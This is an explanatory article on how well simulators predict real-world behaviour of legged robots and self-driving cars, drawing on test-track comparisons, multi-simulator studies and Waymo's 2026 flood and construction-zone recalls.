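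From five starting scenes, the program generated 429 tests for an experimental navigation algorithm. The robot reached its goal in 40.3% of them. In 42.2%, a safety function stopped it close to an obstacle, and in the rest it ran out of time. The robot struggled mainly with gaps narrower than 1.5 metres. A newer algorithm succeeded in 71.2% of the same tests, and the safety function stopped the robot in 7.7%.

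The comparison is biased towards the newer algorithm, because the program had designed the tests to make the older one fail. When the program designed 422 new tests for the newer algorithm, that algorithm's success rate fell only to 68.3%, which suggests that most of the improvement was real. As with the searches for dangerous worker behaviour, neither figure is an estimate of how often ANYmal fails at work.

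ANYbotics then used the program for six months on five of its own algorithms and kept the results confidential. Eight of its engineers answered a survey, and none had more than marginal concerns about the reality gap. One said that every failure they had seen had also appeared in the simulated tests. But this is a small group judging its own company's tool, and Khatiri and colleagues do not report success rates for the same courses in both simulation and reality. Field tests of the current software revealed two new types of failure, which the engineers asked the researchers to recreate in simulation.

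The engineers considered the gap between simulation and reality manageable for navigation partly because ANYmal's walking controller is robust. This supports Truong and colleagues on one point, since a robust controller also made simple training work for Spot. It does not show that a simple model of motion is enough for testing, because the ANYmal simulator included the robot's full dynamics. The simulator simplified the surroundings, and the engineers' main concerns were missing sensor noise, uniform boxes and cylinders, and the lack of moving obstacles.

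### Training a robot and showing that it is safe

A training simulator is good enough if the policy trained in it works on the real robot, which engineers can test directly. A simulator used for safety evidence has to predict what the real robot will do, including in situations too dangerous or rare to test.

In the lobby tests, success rates in simulation differed from those in reality. The policy trained using simple motion with measured errors succeeded in all 15 real runs, although the simulated runs predicted three failures. The order of the policies from the two full-physics simulators was also reversed. Habitat's policy scored 60% in simulation and 40% in reality, while iGibson's scored 20% and 67%. With so few runs, the reversal could be due to chance, but the simulated scores could not have shown which policy to trust near people.

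The simple simulator cannot usefully estimate the risk from some hazards. A simulated robot that jumps from one position to the next cannot slip, trip or fall down stairs, so its simulated probability of falling on someone is zero under any policy, even if the real robot would fall on somebody once in 100,000 crossings.

The policy makes one decision per second, and a person can walk 1.6 metres in that time. To test whether the robot stops for somebody who steps out from behind a bookcase, engineers would therefore have to simulate what happens between decisions, including how quickly the safety function detects the person and how far the robot travels while braking.

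One developer surveyed by Afzal and colleagues wanted a simulator with adjustable physics, simple for trying out ideas and more accurate for validation. Khatiri and colleagues similarly recommend using simulation to search widely for route-planning mistakes and saving physical tests for situations where a robot's sensors may perform poorly. For a walking robot, those include glass doors, dust and steam.

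## A self-driving car on a test track and in a simulated copy of it

On a closed test track, engineers can put a real self-driving car in a dangerous situation without endangering the public. They can also build the same situation in a simulator and see whether the results agree. Fremont, Kim and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). They deliberately staged the same single situation on the track and in the simulator, which leaves almost no room for coverage error, so the differences they found are nearly all response error.

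### A hesitating pedestrian

The track was part of GoMentum Station, a test site in Concord, California, with ordinary junctions, kerbs and lane markings. The researchers drove around it collecting lidar scans and photographs. They turned the scans into a 3D surface that included the bumps and cracks in the road, and covered it with textures from tens of thousands of images. They then loaded this copy into the LGSVL Simulator, which generates camera images and lidar returns for the driving software. The real car was a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo 3.5, Baidu's open-source driving software. The simulated car also ran Apollo.

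In the test, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses the road at 1 metre per second and stops partway. Three numbers describe the pedestrian's movement:

- They start walking 7 to 15 seconds after the car sets off.
- They walk 4 to 7 metres before stopping.
- They pause for 1 to 3 seconds.

*A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) calls such a set of ranges a logical scenario and a set of exact values a concrete scenario. A program drew 1,294 concrete scenarios at random and simulated each one. A test counted as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other, which happened in about 2% of cases. This percentage depends on the ranges the researchers chose, so it is not an accident rate.

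The unsafe cases followed no simple rule that a few hand-picked tests would have revealed. The researchers chose seven tests for the track. Two had failed in simulation (F1 and F2), three had passed but were near cases that failed (M1 to M3), and two had passed and were near only other passing cases (S1 and S2).

On the track, a motorised pulley moved a pedestrian dummy across the road. Eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half-day for about 25 runs. At that pace, running all 1,294 tests would have taken about 52 half-days.

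### Simulated and real results

| Test | Result in simulation | Closest distance in simulation | Closest distance in each track run | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | Unsafe | 2.23 m | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | Unsafe | 1.91 m | 2.44, 3.24, 1.58, 2.24 m | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | Safe | 4.05 m | 7.20, 7.89 m | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | Safe | 4.78 m | 3.40, 8.01, 14.38, 8.05, 8.48 m | 0 of 5 |
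| M3 | Safe | 5.85 m | 1.94, 6.36, 5.73 m | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | Safe | 5.45 m | 2.79, 8.50, 7.85 m | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | Safe | 5.95 m | 6.36, 9.00 m | 0 of 2 |

Of the 8 track runs of tests that failed in simulation, 5 were unsafe. In one of the unsafe runs, the car braked, then repeatedly inched forward while the dummy paused, and finally hit it. Of the 15 track runs of tests that passed in simulation, 14 were safe.

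Of the eight track runs of tests that failed in simulation, five also failed (62.5%), but the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 24% to 91%. Of the 15 track runs of tests that passed in simulation, 14 were safe. The interval there runs from 68% to almost 100%, so nearly a third of simulated passes could be unsafe in reality. Both intervals assume that the runs are independent, although the eight runs of failing tests were repeats of only two tests.

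The simulator was probably useful for choosing what to test on the track, but the experiment is too small to measure how often it gives false alarms or false confidence. If the simulated results were unrelated to what happened on the track, at least five of the six unsafe runs would fall among those eight runs less than 1% of the time. The evidence is weaker if one counts tests instead of runs. Both tests that failed in simulation and one of the five that passed produced an unsafe run on the track, which would happen by chance about one time in seven.

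The verdicts don't show how much the distance between the car and the dummy varied. In one run of M3, the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation. In the five runs of M2, the distance ranged from about 3 to 14 metres. In the test that ended in a collision on its first run, the car stayed more than 6 metres away on the fourth. The car stayed further from the dummy than it had in simulation in 17 of the 23 runs. The simulator therefore usually underestimated the distance, but an average would hide the M3 run, where it overestimated the distance by almost 4 metres, which is the dangerous kind of error.

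The 2.5-metre rule is also crude. The car's centre is 2.1 metres from its front bumper but only 0.95 metres from its side. A pedestrian 2.06 metres from the centre is touching the car if directly in front of it, but has about a metre to spare if directly beside it. Some of the runs that broke the rule were therefore not near-collisions.

### Where the differences came from

Some of the error came from the track equipment. The dummy could not start automatically, so someone watched a countdown and triggered it by hand. If that person was half a second late, a car moving at 5 metres per second would be 2.5 metres further along than planned when the dummy set off.

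To separate such errors from the simulator's own, the researchers took four track runs with accurate position records and worked out when and how far the dummy had moved. They then simulated each run five times with those values. The real and simulated paths still differed by 5 to 11 metres or seconds at the worst point. The mismatch score, averaged along the whole path, was 0.9 to 1.4, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 between repeated simulations of the same run.

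Fremont and colleagues suggest several causes but could not measure how much each contributed:

- **Vehicle motion.** The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not model the effect of a slight uphill slope accurately.
- **Starting position.** Apollo refused to drive from the real car's starting point in the simulator, so the researchers had to move the simulated car slightly.
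- **Sensors.** The simulated lidar could return fewer points than the real one, and the camera images were synthetic.
- **Timing.** Apollo ran on different computers in the car and in the simulation.

Even identical simulated tests gave different results. The LGSVL Simulator is deterministic, so the variation must have come from Apollo or its connection to the simulator.

Recordings from the car show what went wrong in the six unsafe runs. In the collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another run, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the other four, its planning software kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and passing first.

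This switching may explain much of the variation. When the software is close to switching between waiting and going, a tiny difference in timing can determine which it does, and the two outcomes put the car several metres apart. The same test can therefore pass on one run and fail on another, so its result is a probability of failure. If it fails half the time, a single simulated run has a 50% chance of missing the failure, while five runs have a 3% chance. Measuring a failure rate of about 60% to within ten percentage points would take roughly 90 runs, or nearly four half-days on the track after setting up.

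### When the simulator cannot keep time

Timing caused more serious trouble in TIGARS, a project on the safety of autonomous road vehicles described in the technical notes *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield and Fletcher, 2020). Its engineers tested a golf cart that used machine learning to control its acceleration, partly to find out how simulated and real test environments differ. The lidar simulation was too slow to run in full, simulated time drifted, and the engineers could not repeat tests exactly. According to University of York guidance based on this work, the simulation tools did not perform as expected, and one of them, ViViD, had many timing issues.

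A slow sensor simulation falls further behind with every scan. If a real lidar delivers ten scans per second but the simulator needs 0.15 seconds to calculate each one, the scans for ten seconds of driving take fifteen seconds to calculate. When everything runs in software, engineers can slow all the clocks to match. When the test includes a real motor, which cannot be slowed in the same way, they have to simplify the simulated lidar, so the driving software receives less data than the real sensor would supply.

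The golf cart's sensors also behaved differently at the laboratory's shortened distances. Distance alone can greatly change how many lidar beams hit a person. If the beams are 2 degrees apart vertically, about ten hit a 1.7-metre-tall person at 5 metres, but only one hits the same person at 50 metres. Software that recognises people in the laboratory may therefore miss them on the road.

The guidance adds that engineers may have to change the system's behaviour to make it work with the simulator. They then need to justify using the results as evidence about the system that will actually drive.

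The timing in a simulator can also mislead. According to the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International, it is usually cleaner than on a vehicle, where clock drift, buffering, network traffic and computing load all occur together. On the vehicle, the software may brake late rather than fail outright. At 30 miles per hour, a delay of a tenth of a second adds 1.3 metres to the stopping distance, more than half of the 2.5 metres that separated safe from unsafe at GoMentum.

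### When two simulators disagree

In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020), Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues ran the same tests in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. They tested PeVi, a system that warns drivers about pedestrians but does not brake. To make the comparison fair, they used a simple scene with a straight road, one car, one pedestrian, and no buildings or shadows.

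A search program varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's position, direction and speed, and found 400 dangerous tests in each simulator. The researchers classed 229 of the PreScan tests and 236 of the Pro-SiVIC tests as unsafe, meaning that the car hit or nearly hit the pedestrian and PeVi had failed to detect them.

These totals are almost the same, but many individual tests had different results in the two simulators. Only 78 of PreScan's 229 unsafe tests (34.1%) were also unsafe in Pro-SiVIC, while 212 of Pro-SiVIC's 236 (89.8%) were also unsafe in PreScan. Of the 151 unsafe PreScan tests that were safe in Pro-SiVIC, 106 were safe because the car and pedestrian no longer came close enough, which suggests that the simulators moved them differently. In the other 45, PeVi detected the pedestrian it had missed in PreScan.

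The simulators also pointed to different weaknesses in PeVi. In PreScan, most unsafe tests involved a car travelling faster than 68 kilometres per hour. In Pro-SiVIC, most depended on the direction the pedestrian was walking. The only consistent finding was that PeVi performed badly above 72 kilometres per hour. Engineers might therefore have tried to fix different problems depending on which simulator they used. Borg and colleagues did not run the tests on a real car, so their results cannot show which simulator was closer to reality.

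Timing was a problem here too. Pro-SiVIC sent data every 40 milliseconds, but the program running PeVi was too slow and lost about one message in five. After each loss, PeVi had to wait 80 milliseconds for new data, during which a car at 72 kilometres per hour travels 1.6 metres. The researchers ran every Pro-SiVIC test 20 times, used the most frequent result, and found that the lost messages did not affect the outcome.

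Borg and colleagues recommend testing in more than one simulator. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) describes a way to combine results from two simulators, giving priority to failures that occur in both. For software that keeps a car in its lane, the combined results predicted failures on a digital twin, a simulated copy of a particular vehicle, better than either simulator alone.

Requiring both simulators to agree on a failure reduces false alarms but can increase false confidence. In the PeVi study, this rule would have discarded 151 of PreScan's 229 unsafe tests, and some of those failures might have been real. Agreement is also weak evidence if both simulators leave out the same thing. For example, if neither simulates sun glare, neither will show the failures it causes.

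### Searching cheaply and confirming in detail

Multi-fidelity testing uses simulators with different levels of detail at different stages. A typical process has three steps:

1. Engineers search through many variations of a situation in a cheap simulator. It usually tells the driving software exactly where other road users are and moves the car according to a simple formula.
2. They rerun the failures and near misses in a detailed simulator, which generates sensor data and calculates the vehicle's physics.
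3. They stage a few of the tests on a track, including some that passed in simulation.

Zhong and colleagues explain that a low-fidelity simulator cannot test the whole driving system because it does not produce the raw sensor data that the system needs. Such a simulator could not have reproduced the GoMentum collision in which Apollo failed to detect the dummy, because it would have given Apollo the dummy's position.

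A failure found in a simpler simulator may also need slightly different conditions to occur in the detailed one. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) uses each failure from the simpler simulator as an example for a learning program. The program starts near the end of the failed run, where little more has to go wrong, and works backwards as it learns to cause the failure in the detailed simulator. This method found failures faster than searching the detailed simulator from scratch, and it rejected failures that occurred only in the simpler one.

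Failures that a low-fidelity simulator misses are harder to deal with, because testers have no reason to re-examine those scenarios. *Scenario-based Validation for Autonomous Vehicles with Different Fidelity Levels* (Malayjerdi, Kaljavesi and colleagues, 2023) reports 15,000 simulations of an autonomous shuttle at several levels of detail. The low-fidelity simulations were faster and easier to run, but they missed details that caused errors in more realistic ones. Changes that improved the shuttle's driving in the low-fidelity simulator also had limited benefit in the detailed one.

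*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) measured this disagreement for two driving systems, testing each in a simulator that takes little compute and in a more detailed one. The results matched in 78.5% of tests of Autoware Mini and 62.3% of tests of FrenetiX. Most of these matches were tests that passed in both simulators. Only 1.7% of each system's tests failed in both. Among tests that failed in at least one simulator, about 7% for Autoware Mini and 4% for FrenetiX failed in both.

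It is unclear whether the low-fidelity simulators mostly missed failures that occurred in the detailed ones or mostly reported failures that did not. The paper's text describes missed failures as more common, but its precision and recall figures imply the opposite. On either reading, the low-fidelity simulators reproduced at most about a quarter of the failures in the detailed ones, so passing on only the failures they found would lose about three-quarters or more.

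To build SimFusion, the researchers ran 592 tests in both simulators and trained a program to predict from a test's settings, such as the car's speed, whether the two verdicts would agree. During the search, SimFusion uses the simpler simulator if agreement looks likely and the detailed one otherwise. The table shows the average number of failures each method found in the same amount of time, counting only those in the detailed simulator.

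| Situation | Cheap simulator only | Detailed simulator only | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing (Autoware Mini) | 17 | 76 | 247 |
| Car cutting in (Autoware Mini) | 0 | 129 | 177 |
| Motorway lane change (FrenetiX) | 6 | 16 | 44 |

SimFusion found more failures in every situation while using the detailed simulator 31% less often than a search that relied on it entirely. But it still missed many. When the researchers reran a sample of tests that had passed in the simpler simulator, 20% failed in the detailed one in the pedestrian situation and 16% in the lane change. The method is therefore useful for finding faults quickly, but a pass in the simpler simulator is poor evidence of safety. The researchers did not repeat the failures on a track, so some may be false alarms from the detailed simulator.

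### A small car with real and simulated parts

The GoMentum comparison could not show which part of the simulator mattered most, because all the parts differed from reality at once. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, replaced simulated parts with real ones in stages. They used a model car on indoor tracks a few metres across and tested it in four ways:

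- Everything was simulated.
- The real car drove, but its software received simulated sensor data.
- The real car drove with real sensor data, into which a program inserted virtual objects.
- Everything was real.

The researchers tested two driving systems. One had learned to steer directly from camera images. The other located obstacles with a depth sensor and planned a path around them. The table gives the number of runs in which the car hit an obstacle or left its lane.

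| Test | All simulated | Real car, simulated sensor data | Real car, mixed sensor data | All real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera system, obstacles on and after a bend | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth-sensor system, same obstacles | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera system, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Depth-sensor system, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

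On the same bend, the simulator showed failures that did not happen in reality for the camera system and missed real failures for the depth-sensor system. Using the real car's motion did not correct the camera system's results and only partly corrected the depth-sensor system's. Also using real sensor data made the number of failures match reality in every test.

The researchers then gave the depth-sensor system the true positions of the obstacles, and it stopped failing on the real track. Errors in detecting obstacles had therefore caused the failures. These errors did not appear in simulation because the simulator supplied ideal sensor data. The simulated car also travelled 30% too far at the same throttle setting, and its left turns were 45% too tight, but these motion errors did not cause the simulator's wrong results for this system.

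This may not hold for a full-size car. The model car averaged only 0.6 metres per second in the throttle tests and could stop within about 20 centimetres. At 30 miles per hour, errors in braking and tyre grip would matter much more. Each test also had only three to eight runs. Even so, few other studies can link a simulator's errors to its test results. In their 2026 review of 235 studies, Lambertenghi and colleagues found only 61 that measured more than one of sensor accuracy, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes.

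Engineers have also begun to connect full-size vehicles to simulators. In *From Code to Road* (2026), a car on a test bench steers, accelerates and brakes while a copy makes the same movements in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. The platform in *Closed-Loop Hybrid Digital Twin Platform for Connected and Automated Vehicle Validation* (2026) uses a radio link to place a copy of a real vehicle in simulated traffic. Both replace the simulated vehicle's motion with real motion. In the model-car tests, using real motion was not enough to correct the results while the sensor data was still simulated.

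### How much fidelity one crossing needs

A simulator needs to be more accurate when a test result is close to the pass-fail limit. F1 broke the 2.5-metre rule by 27 centimetres in simulation. The pedestrian covers that distance in about a quarter of a second, so a timing error of that size could turn the failure into a pass. M3 passed by 3.35 metres, but in one track run the simulated distance was wrong by 3.91 metres, which is more than that margin.

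Correcting the slope of the road or the number of lidar points would not remove all of this error. The track runs of M2 differed from one another by up to 11 metres, so a simulator that produces a single result per test could not match them all. A simulator would have to reproduce how often each outcome occurs, which means modelling the delays in the car's computer and the moments when its sensors stop detecting a person.

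Engineers need less accuracy than this to choose which tests to run on a track, and the GoMentum simulator was probably accurate enough for that. Fremont and colleagues conclude that it was not accurate enough to guarantee the real car's safety through simulation alone.

The part of the car under test determines which parts of the simulation need to be detailed. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *2.7 Using simulation* advises that tests of sensing need simulated data that closely match the raw output of the real sensors and an accurate model of environmental effects, but not a detailed model of the vehicle's motion. A test of emergency braking needs accurate models of the brakes and tyres. A test of the whole car, like the one at GoMentum, needs both realistic sensor data and an accurate model of the car's motion.

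The dummy made the crossing easier to simulate because it followed a fixed path and did not react to the car. A real pedestrian might step back when the car inches forward, or hurry across, and the car would then respond. To simulate a real pedestrian at this crossing, engineers would need a model of how people react to a hesitant car. A robotaxi service would need such models for the traffic of a whole city.

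## A robotaxi service in whole cities

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area and other US cities. It had 4,488 driverless vehicles by November 2026, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). They share the road with people who react to them, unlike the dummy at GoMentum, and they encounter street conditions changed by weather and roadwork.

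### How many miles would show that a robotaxi is safe

Suppose that a fleet causes deaths at random, at a rate of λ per mile. The probability that it drives n miles without a death is e^(−λn). Once this probability falls to 5%, an operator that has seen no deaths can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ. Solving for the distance gives

n = ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ.

At the 2025 US rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, the distance is

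3 / (1.10 × 10^-8) ≈ 273 million miles.

Waymo's figures for its five main service areas add up to 271 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, which is almost exactly that distance. But the calculation applies only if nobody died, whoever was at fault. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a row of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. Counting that death raises the required distance to about 4.74/λ, or 431 million miles.

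The distance needed also grows as human drivers improve. *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, gives a rate of 0.99 deaths per 100 million miles for the first quarter of 2026. An operator would need 303 million miles without a death to show that its robotaxis are at least that safe. To show that they are ten times safer than the 2025 average, it would need 2.7 billion. Waymo drove about 50 million miles between April and June 2026, and at that pace 2.7 billion miles would take more than 13 years.

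The software would change many times in those years, and miles driven by an old version are only indirect evidence about a new one. The calculation also treats every mile as an independent trial. Human drivers' mistakes are mostly independent of each other, but thousands of robotaxis run the same program, so one unusual night can make several of them fail in the same way. The national rate includes driving on country roads and long motorway trips, so it is a poor standard for city taxis.

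Engineers therefore need a way to test each new version before it carries passengers. Waymo (2026) reports that its driving software has covered billions of miles in simulation. How well those miles test the software depends on how the simulator produces the road, the sensor data and the other road users.

### Replaying recorded drives

The simplest method is to feed a recorded drive to the new software and compare its decisions with those of the old version. Nobody has to model the rain, the pedestrians or the sensors' faults, because the recording already contains them. This method works well for checking, for example, whether the new software detects a cyclist that the old version missed.

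It works badly once the new software drives differently, because replay is not closed-loop. Suppose the simulated car brakes at 3 metres per second squared where the real one carried on, and the recorded car behind is following 20 metres back at the same speed. The recorded car never slows down, so it closes the gap in

√(2 × 20 / 3) ≈ 3.7 seconds

and drives into the simulated car. A real driver would almost certainly have braked, so this is a false alarm. Replay can also create false confidence. If a pedestrian in the recording stepped back because the original car edged forward, they will step back again for a car that behaves quite differently.

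The recorded images also become wrong if the new software steers, for example, a metre to the left, because they still show the street from the original car's position. Engineers can avoid this by replaying only the positions of the other road users, but then they no longer test whether the software can detect those road users.

### Simulated road users that react

To make the car behind brake, engineers can give it a rule. A widely used one, the Intelligent Driver Model, sets a driver's acceleration to

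a [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²], where s* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab)).

Here v is the driver's speed, v₀ their preferred speed, s the gap to the car in front and Δv how fast the gap is closing. The driver wants a gap of s*, which is the sum of a minimum distance s₀, the distance covered in time T, and an extra margin when the gap is closing. The constants a and b are the driver's maximum acceleration and comfortable braking.

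For example, suppose a driver is travelling at 15 metres per second, would like to travel at 20, and is 20 metres behind a car that has slowed to 12 metres per second. With s₀ = 2 metres, T = 1.5 seconds, a = 1.5 and b = 2 metres per second squared, the driver wants a gap of about 37 metres and brakes at 4.2 metres per second squared, which avoids the collision seen in the replay.

A simulated driver who follows a braking rule always notices the brake lights and never looks at a phone, so the simulation leaves out some collisions that might really happen. Engineers can add delays and lapses of attention, but they need to know how often real drivers have them. Rules for pedestrians are harder to write because a pedestrian can change direction within a step.

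Learned models take their behaviour from recordings instead. They predict where each road user will move in the next fraction of a second, choose one of the likely movements at random, and repeat the prediction from the new positions. This reproduces habits that nobody would think to write down, such as how far cyclists swing out around a parked van. But small errors can build up until, after several seconds, a car drifts out of its lane. The models also learn least about events that are rare in the recordings, such as a driver going the wrong way down a ramp.

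### Scoring simulated traffic

Waymo runs a public competition for such models, the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. Each entry receives about one second of a recorded scene and simulates the next eight seconds 32 times. The score measures how probable the real outcome was according to those simulations. It gives the most weight to collisions and leaving the road, and also covers speeds, accelerations, distances to other road users and to the edge of the road, and whether vehicles run a red light.

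For example, if a car's speed falls in the same range as the recorded speed in 24 of the 32 versions, the model gave the real outcome a probability of about 0.75 on that measure. Even a perfect model would score below 1, because drivers in the same situation act differently. If half of all drivers wait at a junction and half go, an accurate simulation gives each outcome a probability of 0.5.

TrajTok, the winning entry in 2025, scored 0.7852, and SMART-R1, published later that year, scored 0.7858. A difference of 0.0006 between the leading models is little evidence of which would be the better test for a robotaxi.

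Even a large improvement would leave the frequency of serious harm unknown. At 30 miles per hour, a car covers about 0.07 miles in an eight-second scene. At the 2025 national death rate, roughly one such scene in 1.4 billion would include a death, so a model could leave out every fatal mistake that drivers make with almost no effect on its score. The competition also scores only positions and movements, not what a camera or lidar would register.

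### Scenes rebuilt from sensor data

To test perception as well, engineers can turn a recorded drive into a 3D scene and generate images from new positions. One popular technique, 3D Gaussian splatting, represents the street as a great many small, soft-edged, partly transparent blobs. The program starts with a rough set of blobs, draws the scene from each camera's position, and compares the result with the recorded image. It then adjusts the blobs' positions, shapes, colours and opacity until the two match.

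To colour a pixel, the program works from the nearest blob to the furthest. If the nearest has a brightness of 100 and is 60% opaque, and a solid one behind it has a brightness of 200, the pixel's brightness is

0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 200 = 140.

Because the blobs have positions in space, the program can draw them as seen from a metre further left. If it has rebuilt the other vehicles separately, it can also move them, so engineers can combine a real street with road users that react.

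The method preserves details that an artist building a virtual city would probably miss, such as a faded lane marking or a crooked sign. It has no information about surfaces that the sensors never recorded, like the far side of a parked lorry. Waymo says the images degrade when the simulated route differs too much from the original one. Shadows and reflections also tend to stay as they were recorded. To simulate rain on a street recorded in dry weather, engineers have to add the rain and model how it affects every sensor.

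### World models and the Waymo World Model

A world model can produce a street that no car has recorded. A typical one for driving works roughly as follows:

1. A neural network compresses the latest camera images into a much smaller set of numbers.
2. A second network takes these numbers and the car's next movement and generates the numbers for the next moment. Many continuations are possible, so it picks one partly at random.
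3. A decoder turns the result into an image for each camera. If the model also covers lidar, it produces distances for the laser beams as well.
4. The driving software reacts to this sensor data, and its decision becomes the input for the next step.

The network has no built-in laws of motion, so its results can look right and still be physically wrong. The world model that Google DeepMind used to test robot arms once made an object appear from nowhere. If a traffic cone similarly vanished from a simulated road, a closed lane would become open and the test would be invalid.

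Waymo introduced its own version, the Waymo World Model, on 6 February 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout*, 2026). It builds on Genie 3, a general-purpose Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D environments and learned from a very large collection of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce camera images and lidar data for its own sensors. The company says that most driving simulators of this type learn only from a developer's own road recordings, and that Genie 3's wider training lets Waymo simulate things its fleet has never met, such as a tornado, an elephant and a pedestrian dressed as a tyrannosaur.

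Engineers can control the simulation in three ways:

- **Driving actions.** The simulated car can take a different route from the recorded one, for instance to find out whether it could safely have gone first instead of yielding.
- **Scene layout.** Engineers can change the road, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users.
- **Text.** A written instruction can change the weather or the time of day, or describe an entirely new scene.

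The model can also convert ordinary dashcam video into what Waymo's cameras and lidar would have recorded. Waymo says long scenes are harder because they take more computing and their quality becomes difficult to maintain. It has made a more efficient version of the model for them.

Waymo's announcement contained descriptions and selected videos, but no benchmark results, comparison with real sensor data or independent evaluation. None appears to have followed by the end of November 2026, so there is no public evidence of how often the driving software would behave the same way in a generated scene as in a real one. The generated lidar data deserves particular scrutiny because internet video contains no laser measurements. The model has to infer what Waymo's lidar would return from an elephant or floodwater, and few recordings exist to check it against.

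One of the launch videos showed a flooded suburban cul-de-sac with floating furniture. Less than three months later, a Waymo vehicle drove into floodwater.

### The flooded road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed on 6 May, states that the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. The Washington Times (2026) reports that this happened in San Antonio and that the flood swept the car away without hurting anyone.

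The recall covered all 3,791 vehicles that ran the software, whether or not they had driven into water. Waymo first restricted where and when the cars could drive. From the day of the incident, it used weather controls and map changes to keep them off faster roads that were likely to flood. It was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the report.

This narrowed the operational design domain but didn't improve how the driving software responded to water, so the restrictions could work only where Waymo predicted the flood. They may not have been enough. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the company paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets.

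### The closed construction zones

The June recall concerned freeways. In Phoenix, one Waymo on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars handled closures. On 18 May, seven more entered lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles. Waymo submitted it on 17 June and amended it on 2 July. It describes a defect in which the cars give too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, fail to recognise the construction zone, or both. Between 16 and 29 June, Waymo installed software that recognises construction zones better, gives them higher priority and slows the car when it may be in one. Freeway service began to resume on 25 June.

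The problem returned in the autumn, with eight further incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, as Rivers reports. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, adds that Waymo changed its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three cars entered lanes marked closed by cones. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo stopped using freeways elsewhere too. On 19 November it filed another recall, this time for all 4,488 vehicles, but it did not yet have a permanent remedy.

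### What a recall can reveal about a simulator

The May and June reports don't mention simulation, and both leave the space for the cause of the defect blank. Testing could have failed to prevent these incidents in at least four ways.

**The situation may have been missing from the tests.** This would be a coverage error. The launch video shows that Waymo could generate a flooded cul-de-sac, but not that it had tested the driving software in one. Even a test on such a slow street would not show whether the car could judge the water from far enough away to stop from 40 miles per hour. With half a second to react and braking of 4 metres per second squared, a car needs about 49 metres to stop from that speed, compared with 9 metres from 15 miles per hour. A sensor 2 metres above the ground would view water 49 metres away at an angle of only about 2 degrees.

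**The simulator may have rendered the scene wrongly.** Water 10 centimetres deep can look much like water 60 centimetres deep, and a generated video has no true water depth to check the software's decision against. Faulty rendering is a less likely explanation for the San Antonio incident than for the freeway incidents, because the real car detected the flood. It could still have contributed if simulated floods looked more obviously impassable than real ones.

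**The situation was too rare in the tests.** Suppose a situation occurs once per million miles and the software fails in 5% of cases, which makes one failure per 20 million miles. A test of one million simulated miles with the natural mix of situations would have about a 5% chance of producing at least one failure. A billion miles would produce about 50. Waymo's total of billions of simulated miles is not enough to judge whether its tests would catch such a failure, because it doesn't show how many miles each new version drives or how many of those miles involve floods.

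**The simulation was sound and the software was at fault.** A simulator can present a closed lane correctly and show the car driving into it, but engineers still have to decide what to do. They might judge the failure too rare to delay a release, or their fix might not work. They might also have set the wrong pass mark. The San Antonio car would have passed a test that counted slowing down for floodwater as success.

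The first incident in each series is compatible with all four explanations. The autumn incidents are slightly more informative, because by then Waymo knew about construction zones and had changed its software to deal with them. Its tests very probably included some by then. Either the tests lacked the particular kinds of closure that the cars later met, or they reproduced those closures inaccurately, or Waymo released software that it knew could still fail. An outsider cannot tell which without seeing the simulated tests of the June software.

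NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped, or were about to stop, for a school bus with flashing red lights and then drove on before the lights went out. A simulation that ended when the car stopped would have recorded a success. Waymo installed new software in November 2025, but most of the incidents now under investigation happened after that, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

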